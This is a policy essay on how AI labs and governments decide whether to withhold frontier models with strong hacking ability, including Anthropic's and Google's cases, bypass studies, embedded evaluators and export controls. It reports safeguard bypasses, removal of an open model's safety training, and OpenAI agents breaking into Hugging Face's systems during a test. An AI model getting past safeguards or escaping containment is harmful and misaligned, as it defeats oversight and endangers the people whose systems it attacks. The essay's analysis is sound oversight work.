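On 30 September Google said it would withhold Argon from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Riley reported that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release and was still strengthening safeguards against the model's use in cyberattacks or weapons development.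 Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough. These reasons concern safeguards and a government process, not a capability threshold.

The restriction lasted 13 days, until Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October. Paying developers can now build on the model, and subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans can use it in the Gemini app. Google now withholds only the version without the cyber guardrails. Vetted defenders in the Fairwind Program get that version, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

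Argon presumably did not become less capable in those 13 days, so capability alone can't explain both decisions. Reuters also reported that Google was trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. A company in that position has a reason to conclude that its safeguards are ready. Unless it says beforehand what test the safeguards must pass, outsiders can't tell how much the competition affected the release date.

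Such a test is hard to design because the result depends on what counts as getting past a safeguard. Riegler and colleagues had a group of small models make 225 attempts to get harmful help from each of two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The requests concerned explosives, a phishing email and breaking into a computer. Another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and then one of the researchers read every apparent success to check whether the answer would help someone do harm.

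| Model attacked | Successes according to the AI judge | Answers that the researcher found usable for harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 0% |

The AI judge had often counted Claude's structured refusals as successful bypasses. A rule that rejected any model with a bypass rate above 30% would have rejected both models, though only one had given usable help. The exact figures depend on one person's single reading of the answers. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide also found GPT-4o much worse, but they rated as harmful between 2% and 12% of the Claude answers they scored. Both models are now out of date, but the problem with the measure still matters for any lab that reports how often its safeguards work.

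The rule rightly gives a different result for open weights. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter open model for less than $200 in computing. For anyone willing to spend that much, safeguards do not reduce the model's capability. The same model could therefore be safe enough to sell as a hosted service but too dangerous to publish. A hosted model can also fail the test after release if somebody finds a new way around its safeguards, and a consistent lab would then have to restrict it again.

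Vetted users complicate a capability-based rule. When Google withheld Argon from the public, more than 650 organisations had already joined the Fairwind Program, whose members could use the model with no cyber guardrails. Anthropic had admitted about 50 to Mythos Preview in April. Either number may be defensible, but a rule based on capability after safeguards would forbid both arrangements unless it included an exception for vetted users with defined limits.

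### Defensive milestones

Under a milestone rule, a lab withholds a model until defenders have taken certain steps, such as patching most of the serious flaws that the model found. The rule is attractive because it ties release to the repairs that the delay is meant to allow. Under a fixed two-month delay, the lab could release the model with hardly any of the flaws patched.

However, a release milestone based on the share of reported flaws that have been patched may keep getting harder to reach. The share of Anthropic's reported flaws that maintainers had patched fell from above 16% at the start of September to 12% in early November, because reports grew faster than repairs. If Anthropic had promised in April to wait until maintainers had patched 80%, it would still be withholding Mythos Preview, and each stronger model would find more flaws to patch.

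The lab could also reach 80% sooner by reporting fewer flaws, which defenders would not want. Because the milestone depends on outside volunteers, two labs with equally capable models could wait for very different lengths of time, depending on whose code each had examined.

If capable attackers get a good enough substitute before the milestone is reached, further waiting no longer holds them back, though it still delays casual attackers and defenders who lack access. A milestone rule therefore needs a second condition that ends the wait when such a substitute appears, and this condition brings back the problems of the relative rule.

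Milestones would probably work better for narrower tasks that somebody can finish. A lab could hold back a model until the makers of the main browsers and operating systems had shipped patches for a set list of flaws, with a deadline after which it would release the model anyway. This would protect many people, but it would not protect a hospital's old booking system.

### Models that only the lab's staff can use

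A release rule usually applies to customers, but a model can do harm even if it has none. Someone may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or it may break out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they got into Hugging Face's systems. A developer that withholds a model from the public because of its capability therefore has at least a reason to ask how its own staff are using it.

Riley reported that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon on the day Google withheld it from the public, and that internal teams had the version without cyber guardrails. They were using it for large engineering jobs, such as rewriting the more than 800,000 lines of an operating-system kernel in a safer programming language. Google has good reasons to trust its employees more than strangers. But internal use also gave the company the commercial benefit of a model its competitors could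 not use, so Google lost less from the decision than the public did.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said the models were hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to a limited group, or stop training stronger ones.

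Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they can't show how many employees share their view, and those who spoke anonymously may mainly be the most worried. If they are right that the models are hard to control, keeping the models inside the company is an odd remedy, because the difficulty begins there. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Amodei's essay followed six days later and announced three separate restraints:

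| What Anthropic held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its classifiers for misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | It was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls | No date given |
| The start of pretraining for its next frontier model | It wanted better security for its weights and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

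Pretraining is the first and longest stage of making a language model, so the third restraint concerns a model that does not yet exist. CyberScoop described the six weeks as a delay to a release, but *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describe a delay to training. The models already on sale remained available. Rojas adds that no specific incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

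Of the three, the limits on staff are the most relevant to whether a rule can be applied consistently. Anthropic had let its employees use Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review. It has since restricted a model's internal use for longer while it improved its controls, and it will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to help train later ones. These limits come closer to treating staff and customers alike than anything Anthropic did in April. They also address the risk of a model doing something nobody asked for.

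Amodei's published reasons are not a rule that another lab could copy. He said the wait could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but he did not give a measure of progress that would satisfy the company. The classifiers fell below the standard Anthropic believes more capable models require, but the passage CyberScoop quotes does not include a figure for that standard either.

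Applying one limit to everybody would go too far, because somebody has to use a dangerous model to test it and build its safeguards. A rule could distinguish the staff who study the model from the much larger number, including thousands of engineers rewriting code, who would use it for ordinary work.

### A score for the model or for the system around it

All these rules except the milestone rule require a measure of what a model can do, which labs get by running the model inside a harness. Riegler and colleagues tested how much of such a result is due to the model rather than the harness. They used a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and had several copies of it search for flaws in a program the researchers had written. The program had about 550 lines of code in five files and contained nine planted flaws, each of a different kind. It also contained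 some safe code that looked suspicious, to catch out tools that only search for keywords.

In the full version of the experiment, the models had a lot of help. One component searched the code for patterns that often indicate a flaw. Another ran the program on test inputs the researchers had prepared by hand and on variations the model wrote, while a standard tool checked for memory errors. A further step tidied the models' labels for their findings. The researchers then switched off the pattern search, the handmade inputs and the tidying, and ran the same model on the same program.

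| Version | Flaws found, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Full harness | 9 |
| Without the handmade parts, counting flaws the model triggered with its own inputs | 0 |
| Without the handmade parts, counting vulnerable lines the model pointed to | 2 |

The model named the right kind of flaw for only one of the two lines. Even in the full version, it contributed almost nothing. The pattern search and the handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another component also found the one flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code. Reporting that "a 1.2-billion-parameter model found every flaw" would credit the model with work that people and conventional tools did.

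This is a problem for a rule that considers only the model. If a regulator had set the limit at five flaws out of nine, the same model would have been above it in one harness and below it in the other. The effect also occurs in larger models. Riegler and colleagues cite comparisons on a benchmark of 89 tasks in which one fixed model passed between about 20% and 80% of the tasks, depending on the harness. Two labs with identical models could reach opposite decisions because one had better engineers working on its tests. A lab that wanted to release a model could also, in principle, test it in a poor harness to keep its score below the limit.

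The researchers tested their harness on only one target, with nine planted flaws, and had improved it over five versions against those same flaws. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the harness would do on other software, as they acknowledge. An early version read the answers from comments in the code and reported a false 100%. They also did not try a larger model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger one would have needed the harness at all. Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in real software with little human steering, which suggests that a stronger model needs much less help. Although the experiment is good evidence that a combined score can mislead, it gives little reason to think that an attacker with a laptop can match a frontier model.

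Riegler and colleagues call restriction necessary but not sufficient, and they give a good argument for it. A lab's test shows only the minimum a model can do, because someone else may later build a better harness and get more out of the same model. A lab that can't tell how much more has a reason to limit access as a precaution. This matters most for open weights, which the lab can't withdraw when a better harness appears.

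They also consider the objection that building a good harness takes expertise, so an ordinary attacker without a frontier model is left with a small model, which triggered none of the flaws on its own. They accept this for ordinary attackers but reply that policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the expertise. That reply gives too little weight to casual attackers, who in Commey's calculation affect the case for control more than capable attackers do.

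If capability depends partly on the harness, the person who builds the harness should arguably have some duty to assess it. Riegler and colleagues argue that European law has no clear category for this person. The AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, distributors and importers. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original, and building a harness uses none. Riegler and colleagues would apply the duty to evaluators, integrators and buyers who rely on capability figures. It would not stop an attacker, which is another reason they still want restrictions on models.

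### What a consistent rule would have to specify

A workable rule would probably combine parts of all four. The British and American test of 41 known flaws in V8 can serve as an example, because it measures one important skill and clearly separated the best American models, which averaged 20 full exploits, from Kimi K3, which managed none. The numbers in this sketch are invented, except for the 41 flaws:

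| What the rule must specify | Example |
|---|---|
| The capability | Turning known browser flaws into full exploits |
| The test | 41 flaws, ten attempts at each, with a published harness and a fixed budget of tokens |
| The limit | Success on 10 flaws, or on 8 if the tester thinks a better harness would add more |
| The test of safeguards | A skilled outside team gets 1,000 hours to reach the same limit with the safeguards on |
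| Who may use a model above the limit | The public only behind safeguards that pass; vetted defenders and staff who test the model without them; nobody by download |
| When the limit can change | Once every six months, on evidence about substitutes and repairs |
| What happens after a new bypass | The lab restricts the model again until the safeguards pass |

Under this rule Moonshot could publish Kimi K3, at least as far as browser exploits are concerned, and the American labs could sell their models once the safeguards had passed. Google could not give thousands of engineers an unguarded model for ordinary programming if the model was above the limit. Labs with the same result would be treated the same way, and a rival's earlier release would not change what a lab could do.

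The fixed dates slow the rise of the limit under a relative rule but do not stop it. When an open model passes the limit, the people who revise the limit must either raise it and accept the new danger, or keep it and restrain only those who obey. The example also covers only one skill. A lab would need several such tests for hacking alone, and others for biological weapons and for models that act without permission. Somebody would also have to judge that the limits for all these tests were about equally strict.

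No evidence favours a limit of 10 flaws over 5 or 15, so who sets the limit matters a good deal. Toh and Jain compare three options. Developers can classify their own systems, which is quick but not independently verified. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carry authority but are coarse and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, publishes the criteria and certifies each system against them. That body would need to run its own tests in its own test harness, since a lab that chose the harness could still influence the result.

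## What outsiders can check without legal powers

Until an independent body certifies models in this way, outsiders have to rely on the evidence a lab chooses to share when they judge its decision to withhold a model. They can't repeat the lab's experiments because they can't use the model. The best evidence of danger is a list of unpatched flaws in widely used software, and publishing that list immediately would be reckless. A lab with a dangerous model and a lab that is exaggerating can therefore make very similar announcements.

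### Four explanations for one announcement

Anthropic's own explanation for withholding Mythos Preview was that attackers would misuse it. An outsider has to weigh that against at least three others.

The oldest alternative explanation for withholding a model is marketing. Some AI researchers called OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 a publicity stunt in 2019, and the same suspicion arises whenever a company says its product is too powerful to sell. Another explanation is a shortage of computing power. Critics of Anthropic suggested this in April, and some White House officials reportedly believed it, but Anthropic denied it.

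The third is profit from exclusive access. Commey makes this argument about labs in general, without accusing any of them. Controlled access protects a lab's subscription revenue, keeps users dependent on it and gives it data about how they work, even if the restriction gives defenders no head start. Commey also describes the opposite temptation, which is that a company may release too much because release can win it customers and weaken competitors, while misuse harms strangers.

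More than one of these explanations can be true, since a company that is short of chips may also have a dangerous model. To work out which reason was decisive, it helps to ask what an outsider would expect to see under each explanation.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | Outside testers confirm a large gain over public models, and release follows better safeguards | Testers and the lab |
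| Marketing | The gain shrinks under outside tests, and few of the advertised flaws prove serious | Testers and software maintainers |
| Scarce computing power | Partners run into usage limits, and release follows new capacity | The lab and its cloud suppliers |
| Profit from exclusive access | Prices are far above cost, and the restriction outlasts its stated reason | The lab and its customers |

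Pure marketing is now the least plausible of the four explanations, because Epoch AI's review supported Anthropic's claims about writing exploits. The evidence that Anthropic was short of computing power is mixed. It sold a model of the same class to everyone nine weeks later, so either it had enough capacity in April or it found more by June. But when Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it let most subscribers use only half their weekly allowance on the model, and after a week moved them to usage credits. A company would do that if the model was expensive to run and capacity was tight, but it might also do it just to raise revenue.

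The $100 million in free credits is evidence against Anthropic seeking a quick profit, but companies often use free trials to win customers. Somebody would have to read Anthropic's capacity forecasts and its record of the decision to settle which motive was decisive.

### What a system card can establish

Labs usually publish a system card for a model that people can buy, so a reader who doubts a score can run the test herself. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview without a general release, so readers without access could not check its scores this way. The card was much more detailed than the announcement and included some unflattering results, such as the model's reliance on two flaws in the Firefox test. Admissions like this are fairly good evidence of honesty, because a company that only wanted to impress people would have left them out. Still, Anthropic chose, ran and wrote up most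 of the tests.

Anthropic's risk reports, which cover all its models, have had outside scrutiny that a system card for a withheld model usually lacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the sections on how far AI is automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the section in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

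METR also read a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

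The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one. Neither review was about hacking, but they are relevant here because only someone who saw both versions could have noticed the second problem, and readers of the Mythos Preview system card had only one.

### Flaws that stay secret for a while

In April Anthropic published hashes in place of the details of unpatched flaws. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone with the file can recompute the string, but nobody can practically work back from the string to the file, or find a second file that produces the same string. When Anthropic eventually publishes the details, readers can hash them and confirm that the company had exactly that text in April. (The file should also contain some random characters. Otherwise an attacker could hash likely descriptions of a flaw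 until one matched.)

The text may still describe a trivial bug, or one that a person found without the model. A lab could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and reveal only the ten correct ones, so readers should count the hashes that a lab never explains. The lab also decides when to reveal the text, and it has good reason to wait for a patch. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in early November, so outsiders could not yet examine most of this evidence.

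An outside reviewer could learn more without making anything public. Suppose a lab had published hashes for 1,000 findings and let the reviewer pick 20 at random, read the files in confidence and reproduce the flaws. If all 20 were real, the reviewer could say with 95% confidence that at least 86% of the 1,000 were real. If the reviewer checked 60 and all were real, that minimum would rise from 86% to 95%, at the same level of confidence. The lab must not choose the sample, because it could pick its best findings.

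Even if the flaws are real, a less exceptional model might also have found them. Once the details are public, anybody can investigate this by giving an older model the unpatched code. Anthropic made a similar comparison in June, after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same ones.

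Anthropic wanted that result because it was arguing that the bypass had exposed nothing special. But an outsider with the same code and prompts could repeat the comparison on models that are open to everyone. The older model must have finished training before the flaw became public, or it may reproduce the answer from its training data. It also has to search as much code as the newer model did, because pointing it to the right file removes much of the difficulty.

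### Tests by agreement

Government institutes come closest to testing a withheld model independently. The UK's AI Security Institute designed its own tests of Mythos Preview and published the results itself. But the institute needs the lab to give it access, and the version it receives can affect the results, as happened in its first comparison of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5.

A lab can also decline to take part, as Anthropic reportedly did in September when it left the British institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1. In June Anthropic had promised the US government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Designated government partners would be able to test both the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. That promise is voluntary and covers American partners, so leaving out the British would not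 have broken it. By contrast, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to both the American and British institutes in April so that they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

If only the lab reports the result of such a test, as with the American institute's praise for Fable 5's safeguards, the public might never learn of any criticism.

METR had tested Mythos Preview too, before the public knew the model existed. It had an early version for a limited period in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because the model had reached the limits of METR's method. The measure is also only loosely related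 to hacking, since it mostly covers ordinary software work.

### Partners and outside reviewers

Glasswing's partners know more than most outsiders about what the withheld model can do, because they have used it on their own code. But their praise deserves less weight than their criticism, because they received free credits and depend on Anthropic for continued access, and some sell security products that are easier to sell when people are worried. Until May, their terms also limited what they could tell anyone else.

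Amazon, one of the launch partners, produced the most consequential criticism. Its researchers' report on the bypass led to the export-control order of 12 June. Riegler and colleagues observe that the severity of the bypass was hard to settle because there was no shared way to measure how much it added to what other public models could already do.

Partners' reports would be much more useful if they all stated how much code they searched, how many hours they spent checking the results, how many flaws they confirmed, and how many of those an older model had missed. Readers can't work out an average from success stories, and partners with disappointing results may not write anything.

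A review based on public evidence, such as Epoch AI's, is outside any lab's control, and sceptics can redo its calculations. But the reviewer can use only what others have published, so Epoch AI could say more about writing exploits, for which benchmarks existed, than about finding flaws. A reviewer who hasn't seen a lab's internal records can also do little more than guess at the lab's motives.

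### Evaluators with a desk inside the lab

An evaluator who works inside the company might see some of those records. In a September 2026 essay, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to having such embedded evaluators. They would have lasting access like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

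Anthropic announced Accenture, a large consulting company, as an embedded evaluator on 18 September and METR on 15 October. It has also named SecureBio, which works on biological threats. CyberScoop reported that Amodei mentioned all three in his essay of 30 November. METR and Accenture are more relevant to hacking than SecureBio. Accenture's work includes attacking models to find their weaknesses and testing their safeguards.

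Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

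A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's business, but it is a paid contractor and uses the product this heavily, so it is hard to call it fully independent.

METR is more financially independent. It took no payment for the assessment it published in November, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also has other funding, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

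According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR may publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can make METR remove non-public information, but METR may then disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Accenture's terms are less clear. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

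The assessment in November was an early test of METR's terms. To estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that they could and could not discuss.

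Readers therefore got METR's verdict and a fair idea of how much was missing, but could not check the reasoning. Redaction was lighter in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. How much the public learns depends on how a company uses its right to redact, which can change from one report to the next.

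The role Amodei describes does not include a vote on releases or the power to delay them. Evaluators can object privately, and METR can object in public. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

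Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. The charge of dependence is harder to reconcile with what METR has published, because an evaluator that Anthropic controlled would be unlikely to criticize it publicly. In May, METR said publicly that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

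Both disagreements were about AI speeding up research, so they are only indirect evidence of what an embedded evaluator would do about a model withheld because of its hacking ability. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. (Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work.)

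### A release memorandum

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about a withheld model from all these sources, but much less about why the lab decided as it did. Commey proposes that whoever reviews a release should write a memorandum, with the following contents:

- The period that the decision covers, such as the next twelve months.
- The groups it affects, such as state agencies, criminal gangs, casual attackers, large software companies and small hospitals.
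- The chance that each group will have a comparable capability by the end of that period, both if the lab withholds the model and if it releases it.
- The evidence for how well each group would turn that capability into attacks or protection.
- The events that would reopen the decision.

Commey suggests four such events: the publication of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised repairs. Each should lead to a review before the next generation of models. Under this rule, a lab that withheld a model to give defenders time would have to reconsider if the repairs did not happen. It might then extend the delay, pay for more maintainers or abandon the approach.

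Outsiders could check the memorandum's probabilities even if the lab kept its reasons secret. Suppose Anthropic had forecast in April a 25% chance that a downloadable model could turn a known browser flaw into a full exploit by the end of July. Kimi K3 could not do this in the British and American test, so the forecast would look reasonable. One forecast proves very little, but after 20 forecasts of 25%, about five of the events should have happened. If only one had, readers would have reason to suspect that Anthropic was overstating the danger, intentionally or not.

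Commey designed the memorandum mainly for decisions about publishing weights, so it needs an addition to help test the rival explanations for withholding a model. Commey argues for assessing a lab's profits separately from the security benefits. The lab could disclose how much computing power a general release would have needed, whether it had that much, what it earns from restricted access, and how its own staff use the model. An embedded evaluator could check the figures and publish only whether they supported the lab's account.

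The memorandum should also cover applicants the lab turned away. Commey lists the quality of denials among the evidence that companies providing access to models should collect, along with how often they refuse legitimate requests during an emergency. A lab could let an outside reviewer read 100 randomly chosen refused applications. If the reviewer judged 12 of them to be mistakes, the true error rate among all refusals would probably be between 7% and 20%. Publishing that rate would avoid the main objection to explaining individual refusals, which is that an explanation could tell an impostor which check they had failed.

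The reviewer should also read some successful applications, because a lab could avoid wrongful refusals by admitting everyone. She should be able to send a mistaken refusal back for a new decision, or the review would produce a statistic without helping the applicants who were wrongly refused. For an invitation list like Glasswing's first one, the lab would have to keep a record of who asked to join.

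### The April decision as a test case

Anthropic did not write such a memorandum for Mythos Preview, but one can go through its headings and mark what the public knew.

| Heading | Public on 7 April | Public later | Still not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Anthropic's tests and a few examples of flaws | The AI Security Institute's tests of a newer version, and Epoch AI's review | How many of the flaws older models would have found |
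| Groups that a release would affect | General warnings about attackers, and a plan to help defenders | Anthropic's estimate of how many people an attack on a typical new member could affect | An estimate of how many attackers a release would have equipped |
| Who got access | Eleven named partners and more than 40 unnamed ones | Criteria, and a total of more than 200 | Who asked and did not get in |
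| Time until a substitute | An expectation that such capabilities would spread before long | Test results for rival and open models | When capable attackers had a good enough substitute |
| Period | No end date, but a report due within 90 days | A public version after 63 days | Whether Anthropic had a date in mind |
| What would end the restriction | Safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs | Results of tests on Fable 5's classifiers | The score those classifiers had to reach |
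| Repairs | Hashes for unpatched flaws | Counts of reported and patched flaws | Details of many unpatched flaws, and how many machines have the patches |
| The lab's own interests | Credits and prices | A denial that computing power was short, and the limits on Fable 5 in July | Capacity forecasts, and whether they affected the decision |

Anthropic told the public much more about the model than about its own reasoning. The most important omission is probably the standard the safeguards had to meet. Anthropic named no passing score in April, so a reader can't tell whether the safeguards improved enough to meet the standard or Anthropic lowered it.

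Some of the unknowns are not Anthropic's fault. Nobody could have known in April when a state agency would find a substitute, and perhaps nobody outside that agency knows now. A memorandum would have included an estimate of when this would happen, which people could have compared with the July tests of Kimi K3. Nobody could have counted repairs before maintainers made them either, but Anthropic could have said how many it hoped for.

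### Whether disclosure would help attackers

A lab could reasonably object that parts of a memorandum like this would help criminals. An attacker who learns that a model has found a serious flaw in a particular program knows where to look, even without the details. A list of everyone with access would identify people to bribe or trick, and an account of what the safeguards miss would help someone trying to get past them. The lab should give this information only to evaluators who need it.

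Much of the memorandum carries little risk of helping attackers. A gang would probably gain little from knowing that Anthropic had planned to review its decision in October, or how much computing power a general release would have needed. Estimates of when open models will catch up are slightly more sensitive because they may suggest which models are worth trying, but attackers can test those models themselves.

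Labs also withhold information to keep it from competitors, and they should not present this as protection against attackers. Anthropic told METR that its redactions in November were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". There may also be a safety argument for such redactions, if faster rivals would make the whole field more dangerous, but readers should be able to judge that argument separately. Labs could label each redaction with its reason, such as an unpatched flaw, a person's privacy or a commercial secret, and the evaluator could say whether she agreed.

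Giving the evidence to evaluators also gives thieves another target. METR has disclosed two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed anything sensitive. An evaluator checking unpatched flaws should therefore read the files on the lab's machines and take away only her conclusions. Anthropic already supplies METR's six embedded staff with company equipment, which should make this easier to arrange.

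## When governments review or overrule a release decision

A government can prevent a release, while an embedded evaluator can only object to it. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. The government used export-control law, which regulates what American companies may send abroad. Only ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that disclaimed any new power to license models.

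### The executive order of 2 June

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary way for labs to show the government a model before anyone else gets it. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a particular model is above the threshold, after consulting other officials.

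A lab can ask for such a decision while it is still developing a model. If the model is covered, the lab may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the lab and the government choose together. The review therefore comes before a restricted release like Project Glasswing, not just before a public one. It need not cause much delay, since Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, and a 30-day review could have run from 8 March to the day of the announcement. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

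The order states that this section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A lab may therefore decline to take part, and the order gives the NSA no power to stop a release based on what it finds.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that classified criteria may leave a developer unsure whether its model is covered, and that the public can't comment on them. Some secrecy is justified because it keeps the tests out of models' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats two labs with equally capable models alike.

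Ropes & Gray also expects that a voluntary scheme with many members could become a standard that everyone has to meet. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. Events in the following weeks gave labs a much stronger reason to cooperate.

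### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Soon after the launch on 9 June, the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's account of what came next, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

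At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model in any country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its older models stayed available.

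The directive fitted the reported danger poorly. It did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, and an American extortionist could use the same bypass as a foreign one. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the cybersecurity filters lifted, so a way around Fable's filters gave them nothing new. The government may have been worried mainly about foreign intelligence services, since Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not say how these two models would help those services.

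After two weeks of talks, Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and those of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. Starting with vetted users made sense if the worry was what the public might do. But it also meant that a cabinet secretary, rather than Anthropic as in April, was deciding who could use a model that the company had withheld from the public.

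Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Anthropic gave part of the answer on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on both models. It said it had worked with officials to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in nearly all cases. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards before and after the change. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days.

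### Whether the bypass was serious

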